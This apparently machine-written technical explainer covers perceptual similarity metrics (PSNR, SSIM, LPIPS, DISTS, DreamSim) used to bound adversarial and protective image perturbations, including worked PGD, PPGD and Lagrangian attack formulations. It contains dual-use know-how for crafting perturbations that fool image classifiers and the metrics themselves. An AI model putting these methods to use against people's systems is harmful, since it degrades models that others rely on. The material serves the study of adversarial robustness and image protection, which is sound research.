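# Perceptual similarity metrics for adversarial and protective image perturbations, and how perturbations pass them while failing their purpose

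## What similarity scores are for and how a pass can mislead

Perceptual similarity metrics are formulas that take two images and return a number for how different they look to a person. Engineers use them to check whether a compressed photograph still looks right. The metrics matter more in adversarial machine learning, the study of how deliberate changes to an input make a model fail. Researchers in this field claim to change an image so slightly that a person sees the same picture while a machine handles it differently, and they need measurements to support both parts of that claim. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the original and the altered image.

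An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model errs on it while a person would judge it as before. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly. They then shifted each value in the image by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, in the direction that would raise the classifier's error. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the altered image, which GoogLeNet classifies as a gibbon although a person still sees a panda.

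The owner of an image can use the same technique to add a protective perturbation, which is meant to hinder editing, imitation or recognition by a model. Much of this editing uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images in many small steps. They can turn pure noise into a new picture, or a noised photograph into an edited one, guided by a text prompt at every step. The popular open models work on a compressed numerical description of the picture, which an image encoder produces and a decoder turns back into pixels.

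Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, start from a photograph of two men watching a tennis match. Someone who finds it online can keep the men's heads unchanged, type "A photo of two men in a wedding", and get a believable wedding picture. To prevent this, they perturb the photograph before it is posted so that the encoder's output for it is close to its output for a plain grey image. They call this immunization. Viewers still see two men at a tennis match, but the wedding prompt now produces a picture with obvious flaws. The perturbation is meant only to take away the easy way of making a fake, since anyone with Photoshop and some skill can still make one by hand.

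### One problem, two scores

The panda and the tennis photograph come out of one optimisation problem. In words: among all perturbations that keep the picture close enough to the original, find the one that changes the model's behaviour most. In symbols:

maximise E(x + δ) over δ, subject to D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

Here x is the original image and δ is the perturbation. The effect score E measures how much the perturbation changes what the model does. The closeness score D measures how much the altered image differs from the original, and the budget ε is the largest distance allowed. A score such as SSIM (structural similarity), which equals 1 for identical images, has to be converted to a distance by using 1 − SSIM.

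For the panda, E is the classifier's error on the correct label, and D is the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single value. For editing, *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the traditional form, in which E is the distance between the editor f's output from the protected image, f(x + δ, c), and its output from the original, f(x, c), under the same prompt c. Salman and colleagues instead minimize the distance to a fixed target. In the version that needs less computation, the target is the encoder's representation of a grey image. In the version that needs more, the final output of the full diffusion process has to resemble a grey image.

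A tiny perturbation can have a large effect because an image has so many values. Goodfellow and colleagues show this with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight w and adds up the products. Setting the perturbation δ to ε·sign(w) pushes every product the same way, so the sum grows by ε·m·n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. The L-infinity distance stays at ε however large n becomes. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Its expected contribution is zero, and if all weights are equally large, it typically changes the sum by only ε·m·√n. In that case, for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, the chosen perturbation changes the sum about 388 times as much as typical random noise at the same distance.

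The closeness score compares only the model's inputs, and the effect score compares only its outputs. The same metric can be used for both. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the single symbol d to write the owner's two conditions, that d(x, x̂) should be small and d(f(x̂), f(x)) large, where x̂ is the protected image and f is the model. A high value is therefore a failure in the first condition and a success in the second. The harmful errors also differ, since a closeness score misleads when it understates a visible change and an effect score misleads when it overstates a harmless one. A metric's good record in one role therefore doesn't establish that it is reliable in the other.

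A similarity score means little without a measure of the perturbation's effect, and vice versa. An untouched image is perfectly similar but unprotected, while painting the image black stops any editor but leaves the owner nothing to share. According to *PREEMPT* (Tang and Bharati, 2026), testers usually use a perceptual metric to measure how well a protective perturbation is hidden, then edit the image once and measure how much of its content the result retains.

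### What each side knows and may do

The meaning of a similarity score depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, can change and knows. The attack taxonomy by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by these criteria. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. These terms also apply to attacks on similarity metrics. Because the common metrics have public code, an attacker who wants to fool one usually has white-box access to it.

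Someone who can only query the target model can estimate from its outputs which way to push each pixel, but this takes many queries. Nasery and colleagues estimate that even 1,000 queries to a commercial image editor would take six to eight hours per image. The common alternative is to optimise the perturbation on a surrogate, a model that is available, and hope that it also works on the target. An effect score from the surrogate only predicts the effect on the target, so the perturbation still has to be tested there.

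In protection, the roles are reversed. The owner of a portrait is technically attacking the editing model, and the adversary is the person who wants to edit the portrait. The adversary acts after the image has been protected. In the threat model of Nasery and colleagues, the owner does not know which commercial editor the adversary will use. The threat model allows the adversary to apply ordinary image processing before editing, or to run open models on their own machine to remove the perturbation, which is called purification. It assumes the adversary will not rewrite the prompt to get around the protection, but a real one could. *BlurGuard* (2025) adds two limits that no score on the protected image can reflect: the perturbation does not protect unprotected copies that are already public, and it does not prevent editing by hand.

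Threat models also differ in how much visible change they permit. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) separates the perceptual threat model, in which people must not be able to notice the change, from the unrestricted one, which allows any input that a classifier labels differently from people. A conspicuous patch on a photograph can be a good attack under the unrestricted model, but it would be useless to an owner who wants to share a portrait without visible changes.

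Laidlaw and colleagues write the ideal perceptual constraint as d*(x, x̃) ≤ ε*, where x is the original image, x̃ is the altered image, d* is how different the two appear to people, and ε* is the point at which people begin to notice the difference, which may vary from image to image. Nobody has a formula for d*, and an optimiser cannot get a person's judgement at every step, so every similarity score in use is a proxy for d*.

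### Four kinds of false pass

A false pass occurs when a perturbation meets the required similarity score but fails the purpose the score stands for. The plainest case is a change that stays within budget but is visible to people. A pattern that shifts every pixel value by the same few steps may be invisible in foliage but show as mottling on a cheek or a clear sky, even though the L-infinity distance is the same in both. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), a behavioural study, concludes that pixel norms, SSIM and distances between network responses all fail to match what people can just notice. Metrics can also make the opposite error of rejecting a usable perturbation. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation is almost invisible but produces a large pixel distance.

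A small distance can also hide a change in what the image shows. A few dark pixels can close the gaps in a handwritten 3 and turn it into an 8. A test that keeps the old label then counts the classifier as fooled if it correctly answers "8" and as robust if it wrongly answers "3". *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) treats the second outcome, in which the true label changes but the classifier's answer does not, as a failure in its own right, called an "invariance adversarial example". This can happen within the perturbation budget only if the budget allows a change large enough to alter what the picture shows. The equivalent failure for a protected portrait is that it no longer looks like the sitter, though a viewer who never saw the original might notice no flaw.

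A perturbation can also fool the metric, on purpose or as a side effect. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures the distance between a neural network's internal responses to two images, and 0 means identical. A person can choose a perturbation that visibly marks a portrait but barely changes those responses, so the distance stays close to zero. The German AI initiative appliedAI warns that LPIPS is open to adversarial attack because it relies on the kind of network that adversarial examples mislead. The error with the mottled cheek came from a blunt measure that would misjudge the image whoever had made it. Here the error comes from how the image was made, so the metric can fail even if it has a good record on ordinary photographs.

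A perturbation can pass a score meant to measure its effect while the editor, imitator or recogniser still succeeds. Dong and colleagues give the example of a portrait edited with the prompt "make her a witch". Editing the original produces heavy witch make-up, while editing two protected versions produces features such as a pointed hat. The outputs look very different, so a distance between them suggests strong protection, but the edits of the protected versions still follow the prompt. A diffusion model can give different pictures for the same request, and the make-up was only one of many results that would have satisfied it. Similarly, a face recogniser may rate a protected portrait as less like the sitter's other photographs and still rank her first among the candidates.

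Judging such cases requires a definition of success, and researchers have not agreed on one. Salman and colleagues note that after their encoder-based protection, the two tennis spectators still come out in wedding suits, though with visible artefacts. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, count a protection as fully successful only if the output is noisy and unrelated to the original, so the wedding-suit result falls short. Dong and colleagues accept either a result that misses the instruction or one that is too badly spoiled to use, so under their rule the wedding-suit result succeeds only if the artefacts make it unusable. Their rule seems closer to what an owner cares about, though someone must still judge what "too badly spoiled" means. Tang and Bharati point out that an edit is supposed to change the image, so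 low similarity afterwards may come from the edit alone. They therefore apply the same edits to unprotected images and count only the additional loss of similarity.

### Why optimisation finds a metric's mistakes

Suppose a similarity score matches human judgement on nearly every pair of images but badly understates the difference on a few. A study of ordinary blur and compression may never include those few. An optimiser, however, searches for the largest effect it can achieve within the score's budget, and a more visible change usually allows a larger effect. The search therefore tends to end at pairs whose difference the score understates, so a low average error does not show that the score is reliable under optimisation.

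The effect score can mislead in the same way. The formula for editing rewards distance between two outputs and has no term for whether the edit followed its instruction. If the instruction asks for a witch, changing the colours, the pose or the kind of witch may raise the distance more easily than stopping the edit, and the formula doesn't steer an optimiser towards stopping it.

Metrics built from neural networks are especially easy to mislead, because they share the weakness that makes adversarial examples possible. In 2014, when researchers already used distances between network features to approximate perceptual distance, Goodfellow and colleagues called the resemblance "clearly flawed", since two images that nobody can tell apart may belong to entirely different classes in the network's representation. Laidlaw and colleagues, who use LPIPS as the limit in their own attacks, distinguish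 two set-ups. In a self-bounded attack, the attacked network also measures the distance, so the perturbation has to change the network's output while barely changing the internal responses that lead to it. In an externally-bounded attack, a different network measures the distance, and the optimiser can in principle look for images that change the attacked network's output but barely change the other network's internal responses.

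## Choosing a measure of the difference between two images

The closeness score D in the optimisation problem can range from a simple count of changed values to a comparison of responses inside several neural networks. The choice matters because the same perturbation can be small on one measure and large on another.

A grey patch is enough to show most of the differences between measures. Suppose the pixel values in one patch of a photograph average 128 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and someone changes every value by 8. Raising every value makes the patch slightly lighter, while raising or lowering each value at random makes it grainy.

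### Pixel distances and PSNR

The Lp norms treat the perturbation as a list of n numbers, δ₁ to δₙ, one for each value in the image. Researchers mostly use three of them:

- L0 = how many of the δᵢ differ from zero
- L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L-infinity = the largest |δᵢ|

All three are 0 for identical images. L0, which is strictly a count and not a norm, can rise to n. It doesn't limit how far each value moves, so a white dot on a black coat counts the same as a one-step change in the same place. L-infinity can rise to 255. It limits the size of each change but not how many values change or what pattern they form, so on the grey patch it is 8 for both the brightening and the noise. L2 depends on both the size and the number of changes, but it grows with the image. If every value in a 224 by 224 colour image changes by 8, L2 is about 12.2 with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and it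 doubles if the image has four times as many pixels. An L2 limit therefore means little without the image size and the scale of the values.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, removes the dependence on image size by averaging:

MSE = (δ₁² + … + δₙ²) / n

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means the two images are closer. It is 0 dB between an all-black and an all-white image and infinite between identical ones. The grey patch has a mean squared error of 8² = 64, so its PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(65,025 / 64) = 30.1 dB. Squaring removes the signs of the changes, and their positions don't affect the mean. Changing one value in a hundred by 80 also gives a mean squared error of 64, and so the same PSNR, even if the changed values form a solid block in the middle of a face. An L-infinity budget of 8 guarantees a PSNR of at least 30.1 dB, but an image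 with a PSNR of 30.1 dB can contain changes much larger than 8.

Both kinds of measure remain standard for protective perturbations. *VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier protections against imitation by diffusion models as perturbations within an Lp budget. For its own method, it reports a PSNR of 34.41 dB (a typical change of nearly 5 steps out of 255), an SSIM of 0.89 and an LPIPS below 0.1. The method also uses a model of just-noticeable differences to steer the changes towards places where people are less likely to see them, but PSNR does not account for where changes fall.

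Pixel distances differ from human judgement most clearly for blur and movement. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring an image changes its appearance a great deal but its L2 distance only a little. Most pixels in a photograph have values similar to their neighbours', so averaging changes them only slightly, and the large changes are confined to edges and fine detail. A small sideways shift, like the slight rotation mentioned earlier, changes the appearance little but the L2 distance a great deal, because every edge lands on pixels that used to hold something else.

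### SSIM and the grey patch

SSIM compares the two images one small window at a time. The usual window is 11 by 11 pixels and gives more weight to its centre. For a window x in the original and the matching window y in the altered image,

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] · [(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the mean of a window, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows are light and dark in the same places. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure together. The standard constants, C₁ = (0.01 · 255)² ≈ 6.5 and C₂ = (0.03 · 255)² ≈ 58.5, keep the fractions stable when a window is very dark or very flat. Scores can go as low as −1, though photographs rarely score below 0. Papers report the average SSIM over all windows.

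Uniform brightening raises the mean of the grey patch from 128 to 136 but doesn't change its variance, so the second factor is 1. The first factor is (2 · 128 · 136 + 6.5) / (128² + 136² + 6.5), so SSIM is about 0.998.

Random noise leaves the mean at 128 and adds 8² = 64 to the variance. It has nothing to do with the pattern already in the patch, so on average the covariance stays at σₓ², and SSIM becomes

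(2σₓ² + 58.5) / (2σₓ² + 64 + 58.5)

On a smooth patch with a standard deviation of 10, SSIM is 258.5 / 322.5, or about 0.80. On a textured patch with a standard deviation of 50, it is 5,058.5 / 5,122.5, or about 0.99. On a flat patch, it falls to 0.48. PSNR is 30.1 dB in all three cases.

SSIM has an advantage over PSNR in smooth regions, where grain is easiest to see, because it measures the noise relative to the variance already present. Averaging over the whole image loses much of this advantage. If nine tenths of a photograph are textured and score 0.99 while the remaining tenth is smooth and scores 0.80, the average is 0.97. The photograph would pass a threshold of 0.95 even if the smooth tenth were the sitter's face. The window-by-window scores form a map of the image, and the lowest scores on this map, or the average over the face alone, would reveal the problem.

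As the brightening example suggests, SSIM can also give a high score to an image with large, visible blotches. Suppose the perturbation consists of square blotches 100 pixels wide, each either 8 steps lighter or 8 steps darker than the original. About four fifths of the windows lie wholly inside one blotch, where the change is a uniform shift and SSIM is about 0.998. Even on smooth skin with a standard deviation of 10, the average stays above 0.95, although the viewer sees a mottled cheek. Fine grain with the same L-infinity distance and PSNR scores 0.80. MS-SSIM, a variant that repeats the comparison on shrunken copies of the image, should detect more of the blotching, because the blotches eventually become smaller than the window.

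### Colour differences and CIEDE2000

Many programs compute SSIM on greyscale copies of the images, so they miss colour changes that leave brightness unchanged. CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look, measures these changes. Industries such as printing and paint use it to check whether a colour matches its sample.

The calculation first converts each pixel to CIELAB, a colour space with one coordinate for lightness and two for colour, one running from green to red and the other from blue to yellow. It stretches the green–red coordinate for colours close to grey. It then finds the differences in lightness (ΔL′), in chroma, which is how vivid a colour is (ΔC′), and in hue (ΔH′), and combines them:

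ΔE₀₀ = √[ (ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T · (ΔC′/S_C) · (ΔH′/S_H) ]

The divisors S correct for the eye's uneven sensitivity. S_C, for example, grows with chroma, so a given difference counts for less between two vivid reds than between two greys. R_T corrects for blues. The full formula also has a multiplier for each divisor, which users normally leave at 1. The result is 0 for identical colours and has no fixed maximum. By a common rule of thumb, the smallest difference people notice between colours placed side by side is about 1. The usual score for an image is the average over all pixels.

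Raising a mid-grey pixel from 128 to 136 in all three colour channels gives a perceptual colour difference of about 2.9. Raising only the green channel gives about 6.8, because the grey takes on a green tint. L-infinity is 8 in both cases. By L2 and PSNR, the green-only change is smaller because it alters one value instead of three. Its PSNR is 34.8 dB, compared with 30.1 dB when all three channels change.

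CIEDE2000 compares two uniform patches of colour and does not account for neighbouring pixels. On a flat grey patch, uniform brightening produces an average difference of 2.9 and random noise about 3.0, so the formula barely distinguishes a lighter patch from a grainy one. It works best as a check on colour alongside a measure of structure.

### LPIPS step by step

The measures so far use formulas designed by hand. Zhang and colleagues found that distances between the internal responses of networks trained to classify photographs, such as AlexNet and VGG, matched human judgements better than any of the classic formulas. LPIPS computes a distance from those responses in five steps.

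1. Run both images through the same network and keep the responses at several layers, five for AlexNet. Each layer gives a grid of positions, and at every position there is one number for each channel. A channel responds to one kind of pattern, simple edges and colours in the early layers and more complex shapes in the later ones.
2. Normalise the channels. At each position, divide the responses by the length of the whole list, so that the list has length 1.
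3. Subtract the normalised responses to one image from those to the other.
4. Multiply each channel's difference by a learned weight, square the results and add them up.
5. Average over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

In symbols, with ŷ for the normalised responses, w for the weights, and H and W for the height and width of layer l,

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_positions ‖w_l ⊙ (ŷ_l − ŷ₀_l)‖²

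where ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel.

For example, at one position with two channels, the original image might give responses of 3 and 4, which become 0.6 and 0.8 after division by 5. If the altered image gives 4 and 3, these become 0.8 and 0.6. With weights of 1 and 0.5, this position contributes 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. If the altered image gave 6 and 8 instead, normalisation would turn them into 0.6 and 0.8, and the contribution would be 0. A change that increases all the responses at a position by the same factor therefore adds nothing to the measured difference at that layer.

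The weights come from BAPPS, the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset. Zhang and colleagues collected it with a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test, in which online workers saw a reference patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions, and chose the one closer to the reference. Each choice took about three seconds. The distortions included blur, noise, compression, small spatial warps and artefacts from neural networks. Separate test sets held the output of real programs for tasks such as sharpening video or colouring photographs. The researchers kept the patches small so that people would judge colour and texture rather than the picture's subject.

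To learn the weights, a small additional network takes the LPIPS distances for the two versions in a pair and predicts which version people chose. Training adjusts the weights to fit those choices and keeps the weights nonnegative, so a larger difference in a channel never reduces the distance between two images. The AlexNet version has 1,152 weights. About half of them end up at zero, including nearly 80% of those in the first layer, so a perturbation can change the corresponding responses without increasing the distance, as long as the change does not carry through to channels with nonzero weights.

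A metric's 2AFC score is the share of people who made the same choice as the metric. If four out of five people chose the left version, a metric that also favors it scores 80%. People score only 73.9% because they disagree with one another. Across all the test sets, L2 scores 63.2%, SSIM 63.1%, plain AlexNet responses 68.9% and AlexNet with learned weights 69.8%. Most of the improvement over L2 and SSIM comes from the network's responses, and the learned weights add about one point.

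Retraining the whole AlexNet network on the human judgements, instead of only the weights on its features, raised its score on the researchers' own distortions from 78.7% to 80.6% but lowered its score on the output of real programs from 65.3% to 64.3%. The closer fit to known distortions did not carry over to new ones. This matters for perturbations because BAPPS contains no images that an optimiser altered to mislead a network.

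Zhang and colleagues also examined where a network-based distance and SSIM disagree. The network distance, computed with a different network from the usual LPIPS ones, was more sensitive to blur but gave smaller distances to noise whose neighbouring values are correlated. If LPIPS behaves similarly, that is a drawback for protection, because protective perturbations may well form streaks or swirls.

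### Why LPIPS limits do not carry over between papers

LPIPS has several versions, which give different scores for the same pair of images. IQA-PyTorch, a public library of image-quality measures, offers AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet versions, with the learned weights switched on or off. LPIPS version 0.0 contained a normalisation bug, which version 0.1 corrects. The library uses AlexNet by default, but *Image Quality Assessment* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes VGG with learned weights as the default, so readers cannot be sure which version a paper used unless it names one.

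The input range can also cause errors. According to Lightning AI's *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)*, the function takes values from −1 to 1 unless the user selects 0 to 1. If someone passes in values from 0 to 1 without changing the setting, the network receives two pale images with half the proper contrast, and the function still returns a plausible number.

Laidlaw and colleagues changed the formula for their attacks. They left out the learned weights, so they didn't need to collect human judgements, and took the square root of the final sum, which gives a plain distance instead of a squared one. Even when both versions use the same network and no weights, a squared distance of 0.1 corresponds to a plain distance of about 0.32. Doubling a small perturbation roughly doubles the plain distance but quadruples the squared one.

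The human data behind the weights matter as well. When Ding and colleagues refitted the LPIPS weights to quality ratings of whole images, its rank correlation with people's ratings in TID2013, a standard collection of distorted photographs, rose to 0.82. With the usual weights it was 0.67. (A rank correlation of 1 means that the measure puts the images in the same order as people do.)

A limit such as "LPIPS below 0.1" is meaningful only when the network, weights, exact formula, software version and image size are also specified. Comparing two protections requires scoring both sets of images with the same code. Comparing different metrics is harder. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) notes that a 10% change in one score does not equal a 10% change in another. It avoids this problem by testing whether each metric picks the same image as people do, which needs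 no common scale.

### DISTS and texture

Two photographs of the same lawn look alike although no blade of grass is in the same place. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all compare the images position by position. Ding and colleagues show a case in which all three rate a heavily compressed picture of grass as better than a different crop of the same grass, although people rate the different crop as better.

They designed DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity) to tolerate such replacements. It uses responses from VGG at five layers and adds the image itself as a further layer, which gives 1,475 response maps in all. For each map it computes the mean, the variance and the covariance over the whole image, not over small windows, and puts them into two terms that resemble the factors of SSIM:

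texture: l = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)

structure: s = (2σₓᵧ + c₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)

DISTS = 1 − Σ (α · l + β · s)

The sum runs over all the maps, and the positive weights α and β add up to 1 across them. DISTS is 0 for identical images and normally stays below 1. Training sets the weights both to match human ratings of 81 photographs under 25 kinds of distortion and to give small distances between patches of the same texture.

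Ding and colleagues compared the measures on several collections of human judgements. The first column below gives the 2AFC score on BAPPS, from 0 to 1, and the other columns give rank correlations with people's ratings or rankings. LIVE, like TID2013, is a standard collection of distorted photographs.

| Measure | BAPPS | TID2013 | LIVE | LIVE, shifted by 5% | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
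| PSNR | 0.633 | 0.687 | 0.873 | 0.159 | not tested |
| SSIM | 0.640 | 0.727 | 0.948 | 0.171 | 0.307 |
| LPIPS | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.932 | 0.811 | 0.392 |
| DISTS | 0.689 | 0.830 | 0.954 | 0.948 | 0.910 |

SSIM's rankings on LIVE closely match human rankings, but they become almost unrelated when the images are shifted sideways by 5% of their width. Nobody rated the shifted images. Ding and colleagues assumed that such a small shift leaves perceived quality unchanged. The texture figures come from their own collection of ten textures, which ten people ranked, and DISTS was trained for that kind of task. Ding and colleagues also warn that newer measures may overfit the standard collections because researchers have reused them for so many years. LPIPS agrees with human judgments better than SSIM does on BAPPS but worse on TID2013, so which measure agrees better with people depends on the images.

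DISTS compares statistics computed over the whole image, which gives it its tolerance but also limits it as a closeness score. A mark covering 1% of a portrait barely changes those means and covariances, and DISTS provides no map showing where the damage is. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) proposes a successor that adjusts the balance between texture and structure to the content of the image.

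### DreamSim and the content of the picture

LPIPS and DISTS mainly concern colour, texture and sharpness, so they are poor guides to whether two pictures show a similar object in a similar pose. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) built a metric for this level of similarity, between pixels and broad categories. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make about 20,000 triplets, each with a reference and two variations that might differ in pose, viewpoint, colour or the number of objects. People chose the variation that was more like the reference.

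DreamSim passes each image through large vision models and reduces it to one list of numbers, an embedding. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) names the models as DINO, which learned from images without labels, and CLIP and OpenCLIP, which learned to match images with captions. DreamSim joins their embeddings end to end, after Fu and colleagues adjusted the models to the human choices. The distance is

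DreamSim(x, y) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(y))

where f(x) is the joined embedding and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. The formula could in principle reach 2, but in practice users treat the range as 0 to 1, as *BudgetFusion* (2024) does.

DreamSim agrees with people on 96.16% of the choices in this dataset. This figure is not comparable to the 69.8% that LPIPS scores on BAPPS, because Fu and colleagues kept only triplets on which people agree. BAPPS includes divided votes, so even people score only 73.9% on it. Fu and colleagues also found that DreamSim depends heavily on the object in the foreground, and also on colour and layout.

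DreamSim can miss a subtle perturbation because it is weak on fine detail. The variations in its training data are entirely new pictures rather than the same picture with faint noise added, and the standard code shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which can average away a pixel-level pattern that is clearly visible at full size. It can still do well on some kinds of texture. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared 10,000 pairs of crops from original textures with pairs of an original and a synthetic crop. Of DreamSim, LPIPS and DISTS, DreamSim most consistently assigned the smallest distance to the pairs of originals, although only DISTS was designed for texture.

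### Matching the measure to the use

Speed matters most inside an optimisation loop, which recomputes the score at every step. Pixel norms and PSNR need a single pass over the image, and SSIM and CIEDE2000 need somewhat more arithmetic. LPIPS runs a network, but a small one is enough. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the SqueezeNet version is 2.8 megabytes and scores 70.0%, while the VGG version is 58.9 megabytes and scores 69.2%. The full DreamSim runs three large models, so it suits a final check better than a loop.

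An optimiser also needs gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the score. L0 gives none, because it jumps whenever a value starts to differ. CIEDE2000 has gradients almost everywhere, but they are unreliable at neutral greys, where hue has no meaning. L2, SSIM, LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim all supply usable gradients, but reducing the distance they measure does not always make two images look alike. Ding and colleagues started from pure noise and repeatedly adjusted it to reduce its distance from a photograph. With two older metrics, the distance fell substantially but the result looked nothing like the photograph. Optimising LPIPS recovered most of the photograph but left visible artefacts. Optimising DISTS recovered the photograph, because the metric's extra layer holds the image itself and allows a distance of 0 only for an exact match, but it took many more steps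 than optimising SSIM.

If a perturbation tints the image, CIEDE2000 is the most direct check, and SSIM on a greyscale copy is the worst. If it shifts or bends the picture slightly, DISTS is the best supported of these measures and LPIPS comes second, while the pixel norms, PSNR and SSIM give poor scores to changes that nobody would notice. If it only adds noise, tolerance to such shifts is unnecessary, and SSIM is more useful because its map shows which parts of the picture are degraded.

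Measures of content are mainly useful for judging how much of the original image survives an edit. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (2026) compares source and edited images with LPIPS and with the cosine similarity of their DINO and CLIP embeddings. Closer images have lower LPIPS scores but higher cosine similarities, so a table that mixes these measures is easy to misread. DreamSim suits the same task when pose and layout matter. A low DreamSim distance between a portrait and its protected version shows that the subject and arrangement are the same, but the skin may still be covered in visible grain.

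## Setting a budget and optimising within it

The optimiser must keep the perturbation within the chosen budget ε, as measured by the distance D. It can move any perturbation that exceeds the budget back inside, which is trivial for pixel distances but hard for LPIPS. Alternatively, it can subtract a penalty for the excess from the effect score, but the finished perturbation may then still exceed its stated budget.

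### Projected gradient descent

The panda perturbation was made in a single step that moved every value by the full 0.007. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the perturbation back within the budget if it has gone over. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) describes PGD as the usual choice for most applications.

Each round starts with the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the effect score E rises with each pixel value. The optimiser takes the step that raises E fastest for its size α:

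- L-infinity: δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
- L2: δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂

It then projects the perturbation, replacing it with the nearest permitted one. The permitted perturbed images form a "ball" around the original image, although the L-infinity ball is shaped like a box.

- L-infinity: clip each δᵢ to the range from −ε to ε
- L2: if ‖δ‖₂ is greater than ε, multiply δ by ε / ‖δ‖₂

With an L-infinity budget of 8, a perturbation of (11, −3, 6) is clipped to (8, −3, 6). With an L2 budget of 5, a perturbation of (6, 8), whose length is 10, is scaled down to (3, 4). A final clip keeps the perturbed image's pixel values between 0 and 255.

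To immunize images with PhotoGuard, Salman and colleagues run 200 steps of 2/255 within an L-infinity budget of 16/255. Eight steps in one direction take any value to its limit, which leaves most of the run for revising which values go up and which go down as the gradient changes.

The choice of norm affects how strong and how visible an attack is. According to Tran and colleagues, attacks under the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, are strong against defended classifiers but leave stray pixels that are easy to see in small images. L2 attacks look clean but are weaker. The attack Tran and colleagues propose chooses a norm for each pixel and keeps each group of pixels within a separate budget. It cut one defended classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, to 39.4%, compared with 47.0% for the best single-norm attack tested. But the combined perturbation need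 not satisfy any of the three budgets over the whole image, so some of that advantage may come from a looser limit.

### Why an LPIPS limit is harder to enforce

Laidlaw and colleagues define a neural perceptual threat model, which permits any change to an image as long as a distance computed by a neural network, in their case LPIPS, stays within ε of the original. They measure the effect of a change as the classifier's highest score for a wrong label minus its score for the right one, so a positive value means the classifier is wrong.

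Neither the clipping nor the signed gradient step in PGD carries over to LPIPS. Clipping works for L-infinity because each value has its own limit, whereas LPIPS depends on all the pixels together. No simple formula gives the nearest permitted image, and a blend of two permitted images may exceed the limit. The sign of the gradient is also no longer the best step, because two pixel changes of equal size can affect the LPIPS network very differently.

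Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD), the first of their two attacks, approximates both halves. For a small step, it treats the LPIPS network as linear and describes it by a matrix J, which holds the rate at which each internal response changes with each pixel value. The best step of LPIPS size η then solves

maximise g · δ over δ, subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η

and the answer is proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹g. The inverse favours changes to which the LPIPS network responds weakly. Suppose two independent changes raise the classifier's error at the same rate, but the LPIPS network is ten times less sensitive to the second. The best step then contains a hundred times as much of the second. This is what an attacker wants if people are also insensitive to that change. If they are not, the same formula leads straight to a visible perturbation with a low score.

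For a 224 by 224 colour image, JᵀJ has more than 22 billion entries. PPGD avoids building this matrix and approximates the solution with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which only needs to multiply the matrix by vectors. If the step ends outside the limit, a form of Newton's method uses the slope of the distance to bring the image back inside, usually in two or three iterations. The resulting image meets the limit but isn't necessarily the nearest one that does. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried bisection, which keeps the pattern of the perturbation and searches for a strength at which it meets the limit.

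The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the constraint with a penalty:

maximise L(x̃) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε) over x̃

L is the effect score, d is the LPIPS distance, and λ is the weight on any distance over the limit. The penalty is zero inside the limit. LPA starts with λ at 0.01 and multiplies it by ten, up to 100, whenever a run ends outside the limit. If the last result is still outside, LPA projects it back within the limit.

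Even with the same budget, the search method strongly affects how robust a classifier appears. With distance measured by AlexNet and limited to 0.5, one classifier's accuracy was 45.2% under PPGD with bisection, 28.7% under PPGD with Newton's method, and 2.4% under LPA with Newton's method. Testing only with PPGD and bisection would have greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness.

### When the attacked network also measures the distance

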